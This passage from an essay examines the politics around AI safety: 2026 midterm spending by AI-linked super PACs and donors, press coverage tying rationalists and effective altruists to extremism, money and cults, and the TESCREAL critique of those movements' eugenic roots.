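In the 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic and its employees became the best-known backers of political spending on AI safety. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021. Tallinn, MIRI's other early patron, led its first large round of investment, and FTX later put in $500 million. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism". The company's financial ties to the movement are nevertheless clear, but it also has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its competitors.

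The opposing side organised first, launching Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal regulation, in August 2025. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put its funding at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads the network's central non-profit, Public First Action, which works with three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both.

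Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) noted that federal election law does not require Public First Action to report its donors. The group can spend some of its money on elections, as long as this is not its main activity, or pass money on to the super PACs. The super PACs must name their donors, but for such a gift they need only name Public First Action. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised this lack of openness, but also found gaps in disclosure on the other side. The AI company Perplexity, a government contractor that may not spend money on elections, had given $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate company.

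Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated in July that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. For about two months, hardly anyone outside the two organisations knew about the restriction on the February gift. Newspapers assumed the gift would pay for campaign advertisements, and neither organisation corrected them. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic disclosed the condition only when the publication asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

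The restriction makes it wrong to describe the whole $40 million as campaign money, but it is less strict than it sounds. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking people to urge him to support AI safeguards. Such an advertisement can count as public education because it does not tell anyone how to vote. Anthropic's money could also free other donors' gifts for use in elections.

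*Scripps News* reported that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action. Anthropic's share was probably nearer two-fifths, because Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) had already reported that total in June, three weeks before Anthropic's second gift.

Individuals at the company faced no such restriction. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network. An analysis of federal records in Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March, against about $300,000 from OpenAI employees. The law caps gifts directly to candidates, but campaigns can spend them as they like, on staff and rallies as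 well as advertising. Transformer suggested that effective altruism's focus on where money does the most good might partly explain these donations.

Anthropic also set up a conventional political action committee in April. It is funded by voluntary employee contributions and can support candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

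Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both sides as part of one problem. It counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms, including money from both Anthropic and its opponents. On this view, the ideological differences matter less than the fact that a few people who profit from AI are paying to decide who regulates it. But the two networks wanted different laws and spent heavily against each other.

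### Alex Bores's primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a law on the transparency of advanced AI. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, the super PAC Leading the Future made him its first target. Bores (2026) wrote that he learned in November 2025 that the group would spend "millions" against him, and that three weeks later it said it would spend at least $10 million.

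Some effective altruists were already raising money for Bores. One of them estimated that $85,000 given on 20 October 2025 would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point. The estimate shows how some of his donors thought, but it does not make Bores a member of the movement.

Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, opened with advertisements about Bores's former job at Palantir, the data company that Thiel co-founded. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, also co-founded Palantir. City & State (2026) reported that the group spent nearly $120,000 on the first advertisement in December and $326,000 on the next. Bores's campaign sent the group a letter demanding that it stop making what the campaign called false statements, but the group refused.

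In March 2026, Think Big sent voters a leaflet saying that Bankman-Fried's political network had given Bores more than $100,000 in support, and that "Bankman-Fried's buddies" were now paying for Bores's campaign. CoinDesk confirmed the sum from state election records. Bores was one of only two state-level candidates in New York whom the network had helped.

The leaflet referred to the movement's most notorious donor, but published descriptions of it do not mention effective altruism. Leading the Future's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, did name the movement in a statement quoted by The Verge Today, listing "the Effective Altruist community" among the groups that he said had bought Bores. The committee seems to have expected voters to react more strongly to Palantir and a convicted fraudster than to a philosophy many had never heard of.

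Bores's supporters spent far more on the race than Leading the Future did. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* put spending against him at more than $8 million and super PAC spending for him at more than $19 million. Of the money spent for him, over $13 million came from Public First's Democratic super PAC and $3.3 million from a group funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto executive. Another $2.5 million came from DREAM NYC, whose backers included AI workers and people with links to effective altruism. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that one Anthropic employee gave $290,000 of the $402,510 DREAM NYC had raised by the end of March.

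The money came from committees with several kinds of donor, and Anthropic had forbidden the use of its gifts for elections. Fortune's (2026) description of the spending as $27 million from two AI companies is therefore inaccurate.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who had 39 per cent to Bores's 35 per cent with most votes counted. Lasher had been the favourite from the start. He had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million in backing from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He also promised not to take instructions from either AI faction, and supported a national moratorium on building data centres.

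The result therefore does not clearly show what voters think of AI safety or effective altruism. Bores's chance of winning on prediction markets rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him by making him better known. But the $19 million spent to elect him was not enough to win the seat.

### The general election

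Leading the Future became more cautious after the primary. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Shortly before the November election, *Sledge* found that only 5 per cent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

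Public First said it had spent more than $63 million over the whole campaign, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won. They included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state laws on AI. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats.

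Public First also supported Republicans, including Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Its Republican super PAC had earlier spent about $250,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The network, which had effective altruist donors, was advertising its support for Republicans in 2026, whereas Bankman-Fried had hidden his gifts to them in 2022.

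## How journalists have reported the ties

Most outsiders have learned of these ties from the press. Journalists have repeatedly linked the movements to extremists through shared readers and acquaintances, traced donors' money to government offices and newsrooms, compared rationalists to a cult, and reported gifts from a notorious criminal. Such stories can be accurate and damaging to the people in them without being evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

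### Shared readers and acquaintances

A German newspaper article on neoreaction drew the connection in its simplest form. In an English version that circulated on LessWrong, the author wrote that Yudkowsky had founded MIRI with Thiel's money to develop a benevolent AI. The author explained that benevolence was necessary because the AI would become cleverer than people and so gain power over them. Neoreactionaries also connect intelligence with politics, the author wrote, because they attribute social inequality to genetic differences in intelligence between ethnic groups.

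Thiel did fund MIRI, although his first recorded gift came about five years after it began. The passage's only other link between Yudkowsky and the neoreactionaries is the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky was making a prediction about machines, while the neoreactionaries were making a claim about race, and neither depends on the other. A LessWrong user dismissed the passage as a poorly thought-out attack. The passage has no bearing on the danger of AI, and the only conduct it documents is that MIRI took Thiel's money.

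The dispute over Slate Star Codex was longer and more complicated. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander says the *New York Times* approached him in early 2020, expressing interest in his early warnings about the coronavirus. The reporter, Cade Metz, had found out his surname and intended to print it. Alexander objected that his psychiatric patients could then read his daily thoughts, and that strangers might stalk or attack him. In June he deleted the blog and replaced it with a protest, which 513,000 people read.

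The *New Yorker* covered the row first, in July 2020. Its writer, Gideon Lewis-Kraus, did not print the surname. He wrote that rationalists had "given safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas", including scientific racism and neoreaction, and that they took pride in debating the people who held them. But he also explained their reason, which was that a vile idea does more harm as forbidden knowledge than it does after someone has refuted it. David Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, called the piece "reasonably fair" and thought it was harder on Silicon Valley's overreaction than on the blog. (Friedman, an economist, is the father of Patri Friedman, so he was hardly a hostile reader.)

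Metz's own article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared in February 2021 and provoked a much angrier response. In the most disputed passage, Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" in a blog post with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a book that connected IQ with race. In the next sentence, he added that Alexander had elsewhere noted Murray's belief that Black people are less intelligent for genetic reasons.

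Alexander replied that the post in which he agreed with Murray was about poverty. Both men doubted that a 55-year-old lorry driver in Kentucky could learn to write software, and both favoured giving such people a guaranteed income. Each of Metz's sentences was true, but together they suggested that Alexander shared Murray's view of race, which Alexander had not stated in either post.

In March 2024 the rationalist blogger ZMD put this objection to Metz in person. In the transcript, *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, Metz insisted that what he had written was true. He said that Alexander and his readers often discussed race and intelligence, in print and elsewhere, and that there was a lot of "dancing around those areas". If the private email about race that Topher Brennan published just after the article is genuine, it suggests that Metz's suspicion was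 better founded than the evidence he gave for it. But readers of the article could not have learned Alexander's private views from the two posts Metz cited.

Metz also connected Alexander with right-wing figures in Silicon Valley, including Thiel. Alexander answered that he had a friend who knew Thiel and that he had once exchanged about two sentences with Thiel at a party. He added that he was a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden. On this evidence, the personal tie to Thiel is too slight to support any conclusion about Alexander's politics.

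A more serious question was whether the blog was a gateway to right-wing extremism. Metz discussed this with Kelsey Piper, a journalist sympathetic to the rationalists, and reported that she wanted him to "somehow prove statistically which side was right". Piper later told ZMD that she had suggested ways to check the claim, such as looking at the blog's annual reader surveys or at traffic to right-wing sites. This was good advice, since a few quotations cannot show what happened to several thousand readers. The surveys alone would not have settled the question either, since they did not follow readers over time.

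Boing Boing (2021) called the article's thesis that technology magnates were close to the far right "serious", but found it tenuous to place Slate Star Codex at the centre of that culture. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, rejected the thesis itself, pointing out that after years of Slate Star Codex, technology companies had supported the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Trump from their platforms. That evidence is weaker now because several of the industry's leaders supported Trump in 2024, though it still seems unlikely that the blog changed their minds.

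Alexander believed that the *Times* had misrepresented him in revenge for his protest. *The Framers and the Framed*, a Scholar's Stage essay that was also very critical of Metz, offers a more plausible explanation. It argues that reporters have to reduce thousands of people to a few facts that fit on a page, and that if they expect a certain kind of internet subculture, they will find it, even without malice. The essay contrasts Metz with Lewis-Kraus, who had taken the trouble to understand the community. Most readers of Alexander's blog disagreed with parts of Lewis-Kraus's article but accepted it as fair journalism.

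Both American articles are relevant to how rationalists behave, especially to the drawbacks of debating almost anyone. Neither was mainly about whether AI might destroy humanity, and neither is evidence on that question. The dispute over Alexander's surname has no bearing on the rationalists' conduct or on AI risk. Metz thought readers should know an influential writer's name, Alexander thought he was entitled to withhold it, and one can agree with either of them without having any view of rationalism.

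### Money in Congress and in newsrooms

Politico's October 2023 investigation had a firmer factual basis because it concerned salaries. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for *Fortune*. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI companies.

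Politico implied that the donors were steering Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. The New American reported a reply from Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, who denied that the foundation had a say in selecting, training or placing fellows. He said that Horizon was a separate organisation, whose staff had started the fellowship while working as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they could set up their own legal entity. His account is compatible with Horizon being independent in its daily work, but it also confirms that the programme's origins were closely tied to its funder.

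*Fortune*'s summary called the influence covert, which is only partly fair. The Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced an announcement from that summer that the 2023 fellows were starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, so the programme's existence was public. Politico performed a service by finding out which adviser in which office had a salary from the movement's largest donor, which would have been much harder for a voter or a lobbyist to learn.

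The story changed as other outlets retold it. Lazzaro presented it as Silicon Valley influence and urged readers to understand the "commercial motives" behind regulation. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing". Both descriptions have some basis, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and given heavily to Democrats. But knowing who paid the fellows is not enough to tell whether the donors wanted profit, a Democratic policy or protection from AI.

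Reporters later found that the same donors were funding journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022, places journalists in newsrooms for several months and pays them to cover AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* listed its funders as Open Philanthropy, the EA Infrastructure Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risk. The host newsrooms included Bloomberg, *Time*, the *Guardian* and NBC News.

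*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) described a case in which this arrangement caused a definite conflict of interest. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against non-profits that had criticised it. The story included the Future of Life Institute, which helped to fund the fellowship. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the reporter's funding, though not about the reporting itself, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

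Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre never directs coverage and that the host newsrooms have full control. Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, also denied any part in coverage decisions. People at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervised the fellows. These safeguards address the charge that donors dictate articles, but they do less to limit donors' influence over which subjects get covered. A donor who pays for reporters on one subject will get more stories about it, even if every story is fair. Tani, whose own publication had briefly hosted a fellow, advised editors to think twice before accepting journalists paid by an outside group with a point of view.

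In May 2026 the *New York Post* claimed that effective altruism, which it called "cult-like", had "embedded over 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms" to spread its philosophy. The article described the Tarbell fellowships but also discussed Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who had encouraged readers to give to charities recommended by GiveWell. These charities provide mosquito nets and vitamin supplements to poor families.

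An effective altruist blogger published a reply to the movement's own readers, *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*. It accepted that there might be 80 such journalists, depending on how one counts, and asked why that mattered, since newsrooms also employ vegetarians and Mormons. The reply also listed factual errors in the *Post*'s article, such as the claim that effective altruists consider foreign aid inefficient, when many of them had campaigned against cuts to it.

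The comparison with vegetarians works for Klein, who recommended a charity under his own name, but not for a Tarbell fellow, because no vegetarian organisation is paying a reporter's salary to cover the meat industry. The *Post* described both as "embedded", which made a disclosed fellowship and a columnist's opinion look like parts of one operation. A useful list would have separated journalists whose salaries came from the movement's donors from those who merely agreed with it.

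Stories about money mainly concern conduct, which is judged by whether readers, voters and colleagues could see who was paying. They also bear indirectly on AI risk, because people may take the number of articles or advisers expressing worry as a sign that many independent observers have become worried. If the same few donors are paying for them, the number is weaker evidence of that, though the facts in any one article may still be correct.

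### Rationalists as a cult

The most violent example journalists have used in comparing the rationalist movement to a cult is the Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz. They combined rationalist ideas with veganism and anarchism. They came out of the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area and then turned against it, accusing its organisations of discriminating against transgender people, misusing donations and ignoring animals in their plans for a friendly AI.

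The group became widely known in January 2025, after a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont. Investigators suspected people connected with the group of involvement in his death and in the deaths of a California landlord and a married couple in Pennsylvania. The Associated Press called the group cult-like, and writers in the *New York Times* and the *Boston Globe* compared it to the Manson Family, the commune whose members committed a series of murders in California in 1969.

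Leading rationalists did not defend the Zizians. Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that the Zizians had attacked, likened their beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. People disagreed about how far the wider community was responsible. Some journalists argued reasonably that the community had problems of its own, because several rationalists had suffered mental health crises, partly from the stress of believing that humanity's survival depended on them and a few friends. A community that teaches this to young people has some duty to look after them.

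However, the killings are poor evidence about rationalists in general. The group was tiny, while about 7,000 people answered each of Alexander's reader surveys. The killings also have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. None of the four victims worked on AI, and the killings do not appear to have been attempts to stop anyone from building it.

In August 2025 Metz wrote about the rationalists again in the *New York Times*, this time focusing on religion. He reported that the movement had directed hundreds of millions of dollars to companies, laboratories and think tanks, and had influenced the failed attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023. Greg Epstein, a scholar of religion, told him that a group with so much money and such an "eccentric vision" needed little more to count as a cult.

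By that standard, a movement gets closer to being a cult whenever it raises more money or becomes more ambitious, however it treats its members. A reader who commented on the reply to the *New York Post* suggested better criteria. The reader, who gave to effective charities but was reluctant to identify as an effective altruist, mentioned hostility to criticism, intrusion into the most intimate decisions, and shaming people who could be doing more good. Reporters can investigate these practices, and some former rationalists have made similar complaints. But both movements are loose networks without a leader who can expel people, and their members constantly argue with one another in public.

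If people in a closed group agree because they would lose their friends by disagreeing, their agreement is weak evidence that their beliefs are true. This is a reason to give less weight to how many rationalists hold a view. Their arguments about AI still need a separate answer, particularly since many people outside the community now share the concern.

### Jeffrey Epstein's gifts

The financier Jeffrey Epstein pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor. In July 2019, weeks after his arrest on federal sex-trafficking charges, the *New York Times* reported that he had told scientists and others that he planned to spread his genes by having many women bear his children at his New Mexico ranch. The paper found no evidence that he had carried out the plan. It linked the plan to his interest in transhumanism, and reported that one of his charities gave $20,000 in 2011 to Humanity+,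 formerly the World Transhumanist Association.

Jeffrey Epstein's foundation had also helped pay the salary of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and vice-chairman of Humanity+. Goertzel told the *Times* that he did not want to talk about Epstein, and that what he was reading about him was disturbing and went far beyond what he had understood.

Humanity+ accepted Epstein's gift three years after his conviction, so it is fair to ask why. Many others took his money, including Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which received far larger sums. That makes the decision less unusual but no more defensible. The implication that transhumanism attracted Epstein because it resembled his own plan is harder to assess, because it concerns his motives and people can misuse almost any idea about heredity.

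This story is an especially weak way to discredit the fear of AI, because Goertzel, the AI researcher whose salary Epstein had helped to pay, was a prominent opponent of Yudkowsky's argument for that fear. In 2010 Goertzel had published a long criticism of what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that an advanced AI would very probably destroy humanity unless its makers had first proved it safe.

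### Explaining the movement

In autumn 2026, as the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, some news organisations tried to explain the movement to readers who had never heard of it. An explainer by the news agency AFP, carried in Hong Kong by The Standard, began with the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that if people should ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, they should also make sacrifices to save distant strangers. It then traced the movement from this idea through charity evaluation to global catastrophes and AI.

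The AFP explainer reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he is not an effective altruist. It also reported that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, was once Amodei's roommate and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, an Anthropic co-founder, and that Bankman-Fried was an early investor in the company. AFP did not claim that these ties disproved Amodei's denial. The explainer also described what the movement's supporters believe.

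A leading article in *The Economist*, also published by the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, complained that critics of AI "doomerism" often "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball". The magazine credited effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress and accepted that they had a point about its risks, but it criticised their ethics. It argued that nobody can reliably add up the interests of trillions of future people, and that extinction is so terrible that even a small chance of it can outweigh every present need in such a calculation.

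This objection bears on the case for acting against AI risk, unlike the stories about readers, donors and cults. It applies best to people who think the danger is very unlikely but give it priority because so many people could live in the future. It has less force against MacAskill and Ord. According to the blogger's reply to the *New York Post*, they put the chance of extinction from AI at about 2 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. If either figure is roughly right, someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to worry.

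*The Economist* was also concerned about power. It warned that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley trust only themselves with AI, and that a small group pursuing a single goal could go badly wrong, much as they fear a machine might. That danger would remain even if all their predictions about the technology were correct.

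## The critique from the left: one ideology with eugenic roots

The most influential criticism from the left treats these movements as a single ideology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the case in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper that the online journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. Their acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Modern cosmism, whose main advocate is Ben Goertzel, holds that humans should merge with machines, spread through space and eventually re-engineer the universe itself.)

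Both authors had dealt with these movements for years. Torres was a longtermist before deciding that longtermism was dangerous. Gebru, who says Google fired her over her concerns about large language models, now runs an institute that studies the harm AI does to workers and minorities. Their paper appeared in a special issue edited by Burrell and Metcalf. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argued that a few wealthy industrialists limit what mainstream computer science journals will print.

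Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share their origins and many of their members. They trace transhumanism to Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They say the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task. In their view, these people are pursuing a utopia and use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm they do on the way. Some of these claims have much better support than others, and a reader can accept one without accepting the rest.

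### One movement or seven

The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public discussion, Torres explained that the two authors could hardly mention Bostrom without listing his ties to almost every movement in the bundle. Bostrom was even a close colleague of the cosmist Goertzel, and his Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

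The funders overlap as well. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper, names Musk and Tallinn alongside Thiel as early backers of DeepMind. It also reports that people aligned with the bundle supplied most of the $704 million that Anthropic raised within a year of its founding. The guide contains some careless errors. It lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, although the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

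Ozy Brennan wrote the main reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, for Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Brennan objects that the label groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects AI to wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history and thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented.

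Brennan accepts that the two men share some unusual assumptions, such as that human minds are not special and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats also share beliefs that would stand out to someone from the Middle Ages, such as a belief in elections and free speech, but a politician's belief in elections does not predict how she will vote.

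Torres had partly anticipated this objection. In the Truthdig discussion, Torres divided the movement into accelerationists and "doomers", who imagine the same future in space but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* notes that Andreessen for a time included the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. But the disagreement between the two camps determines whether someone wants to speed AI up or ban it, so the label is of little use for predicting what the people it describes will ask governments to do.

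The claim about shared origins and members is sound for the best-known founders, writers and donors, but weak for the thousands of people who read or follow them. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven doctrines. Few ordinary members would qualify, since most LessWrong users in the 2016 survey did not even call themselves effective altruists.

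The overlap is another reason to give little weight to agreement within the circle. But Gebru pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, had not belonged to the bundle. She attributed their alarm to contact with people who had, such as Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. That may explain when they began to worry, but both had worked on the technology for decades and could judge the arguments for themselves.

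### Julian Huxley and the descent from eugenics

The British scientist Francis Galton argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities, and that careful marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children and those they considered unfit to have fewer. California sterilised people by force from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model.

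Julian Huxley connects this history with transhumanism. In a 1957 essay he used the word for the belief that humanity could "transcend itself", partly by controlling "the mechanisms of heredity". He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Nobody disputes these facts, which make it hard to claim that hostile critics invented the link between eugenics and transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres argue that modern transhumanism is a second wave of eugenics. In Jaiswal's summary of the argument (*The TESCREAL Bundle*, 2025), the early eugenicists could change the population only slowly, by influencing who had children. Genetic engineering later made it possible, in theory, to "improve" people within a single generation. Transhumanists say that individuals should make these choices for themselves, a position philosophers sometimes call "liberal eugenics". Torres doubts that it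 would stay liberal in practice.

Transhumanists can answer that a movement's origins do not determine what it stands for today, and that the difference between choice and compulsion matters. Eugenicists gave the state power over who could have children. Hughes wanted the state to test enhancements and help poorer people pay for them, but not to force anyone to use them. This is a good answer to the charge that transhumanists want to repeat the crimes of the early twentieth century, but a weaker one to people with disabilities, who may reasonably worry that if most parents select against the same conditions, society will become less willing to support those who have them.

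Defenders can also point to transhumanism's socialist forerunners. In his 1923 lecture *Daedalus*, the biologist Haldane imagined a future in which most children develop outside the womb. The physicist Bernal predicted in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) that people would replace most of their bodies with machines and live in globes in space. But this ancestry does not clear transhumanism of eugenics, because many socialists of the time were eugenicists. Haldane's imagined society uses artificial wombs to breed each generation from a few superior men and women. He later became a prominent critic of compulsory sterilisation and of the eugenics movement's class prejudice.

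It is much harder to trace the other movements back to eugenics. Someone can pay for mosquito nets, or try to reason better, without wanting to alter the human species. Gebru conceded in the Truthdig discussion that the "REAL" part of the acronym (rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) "does not have to be transhumanist". She thought all seven movements shared a utilitarian wish to maximise something. She may be right, but utilitarianism is about a century older than eugenics, and many utilitarians reject eugenics.

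Gebru and Torres are right, then, about the eugenic roots of transhumanism, but only partly right about those of the bundle as a whole. Neither point bears on whether engineers could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

### Bostrom's email and the evidence of prejudice

The best-known evidence that the old prejudices persisted is an email Bostrom sent to the extropian mailing list in 1996, when he was a student in London. According to Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and added, "I like that sentence and think it is true." He also used a racial slur.

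The subscribers were discussing offensive ways of communicating. A longer extract in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* shows that Bostrom acknowledged he might be wrong about the facts. He used the slur to illustrate how he thought most people would interpret his sentence. He would welcome such bluntness himself, but he concluded that it might be a poor way to persuade outsiders. This context explains why he used the slur but does not make the opinion any better.

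Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archive. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting and said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He also said it did not represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with the words "think it is true". He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare for some differences in cognitive capacity, and left it to people with more knowledge to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

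Oxford opened an investigation. A spokesperson told Cherwell, the student newspaper, that the university "condemns in the strongest terms possible" the views in the email, and one student told the paper that the email "tainted" her time at Oxford. Bostrom's page now includes an extract from the investigation's outcome, dated 10 August 2023, in which the investigators told him "we do not consider you to be a racist" and said they believed his apology was sincere.

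Gebru and Torres have other evidence. Globaia mentions more extropian messages from 1996, in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence and some members worried that journalists would call the movement neo-Nazi. It also describes a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested to judge people's potential value to effective altruism. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that someone with an IQ of 100 would have lost points and that only an IQ above 120 could earn any. The score also rated people working on poverty or climate change low and those working on AI highest.

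Another of their examples is weaker than it looks. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that humanity would become less intelligent because less intelligent people have more children. This was a standard eugenicist fear, so its inclusion is some evidence for their argument. But Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising, and that natural selection works too slowly to matter before other developments overtake it.

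Torres said in the Truthdig discussion that "once you start looking" for such attitudes, they appear everywhere. But anyone who searches decades of emails, blogs and papers by thousands of people will find some bigotry, and a collection of quotations cannot show how common it is, or whether it is more common than among other programmers or philosophers. Brennan's essay, the movement's best-known defence, does not address this evidence at all, which is a serious gap. Together with the email about race attributed to Scott Alexander, the evidence suggests that several admired figures took claims about racial differences in intelligence seriously, but it does not establish that such views are widespread.

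Gebru and Torres also say that these attitudes lead to AI systems that harm marginalised groups. Many of those harms have a simpler explanation, which Gebru's own research helped establish. Developers train models on huge, rarely checked collections of text and images from the internet, and the models reproduce the prejudices in them. Someone with no interest in IQ or eugenics could build a biased model this way.

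Prejudice among a movement's leaders would be a good reason not to let them decide whose interests a powerful AI should serve, but it would not make the AI any safer.

### Utopia and the race to build AGI

Gebru and Torres argue that people are racing to build AGI because they expect it to create a utopia. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI, published in 2007, and stated that he aimed to create a "transhuman" form of it. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI", went on to co-found DeepMind. OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised "unlimited intelligence and energy" before the end of the decade. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that the default outcome of a badly designed AGI was doom, but he still thought people should build a well-designed one.

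On this view, hope and fear of AGI are "two sides of the same coin", because both depend on how much longtermists think is at stake. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could support 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. If someone simply multiplies probabilities by lives, then reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion (10<sup>-18</sup>) is worth 10<sup>40</sup> lives, far more than the eight billion people now alive. Torres left longtermism partly because of reading about utopian movements that turned violent, and asks whether people who believe they are working toward paradise could justify any means of reaching it.

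Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every school test their principles with extreme examples, which they seldom act on. When longtermist reasoning implies that one should sacrifice living people for a tiny reduction in risk, longtermist philosophers mostly treat that conclusion as a paradox to solve. The largest effective altruist donors split their money between helping present and future people. Most people who worry about AI expect the danger within decades and do not think it is tiny, so they do not need to appeal to astronomical numbers of future people.

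Bankman-Fried's fraud is an awkward case for Brennan, who says effective altruists universally condemned it. Their condemnation is relevant, but it came after the fraud and cannot rule out that this way of thinking made it easier for Bankman-Fried to take other people's money. Still, one criminal is weak evidence that a whole movement is prepared to sacrifice people alive today.

Ideology best explains the race to build AGI in its early years, when the movements' patrons were helping to pay for DeepMind. But the ambition is older than any of the organised movements. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched the field of AI already aimed at machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities". Profit is enough to explain much of the later investment. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months of its release in 2022, and Microsoft reportedly raised its investment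 in OpenAI to $10 billion the following year. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI do not share the ideologies, so the race would probably continue even if the ideologies disappeared.

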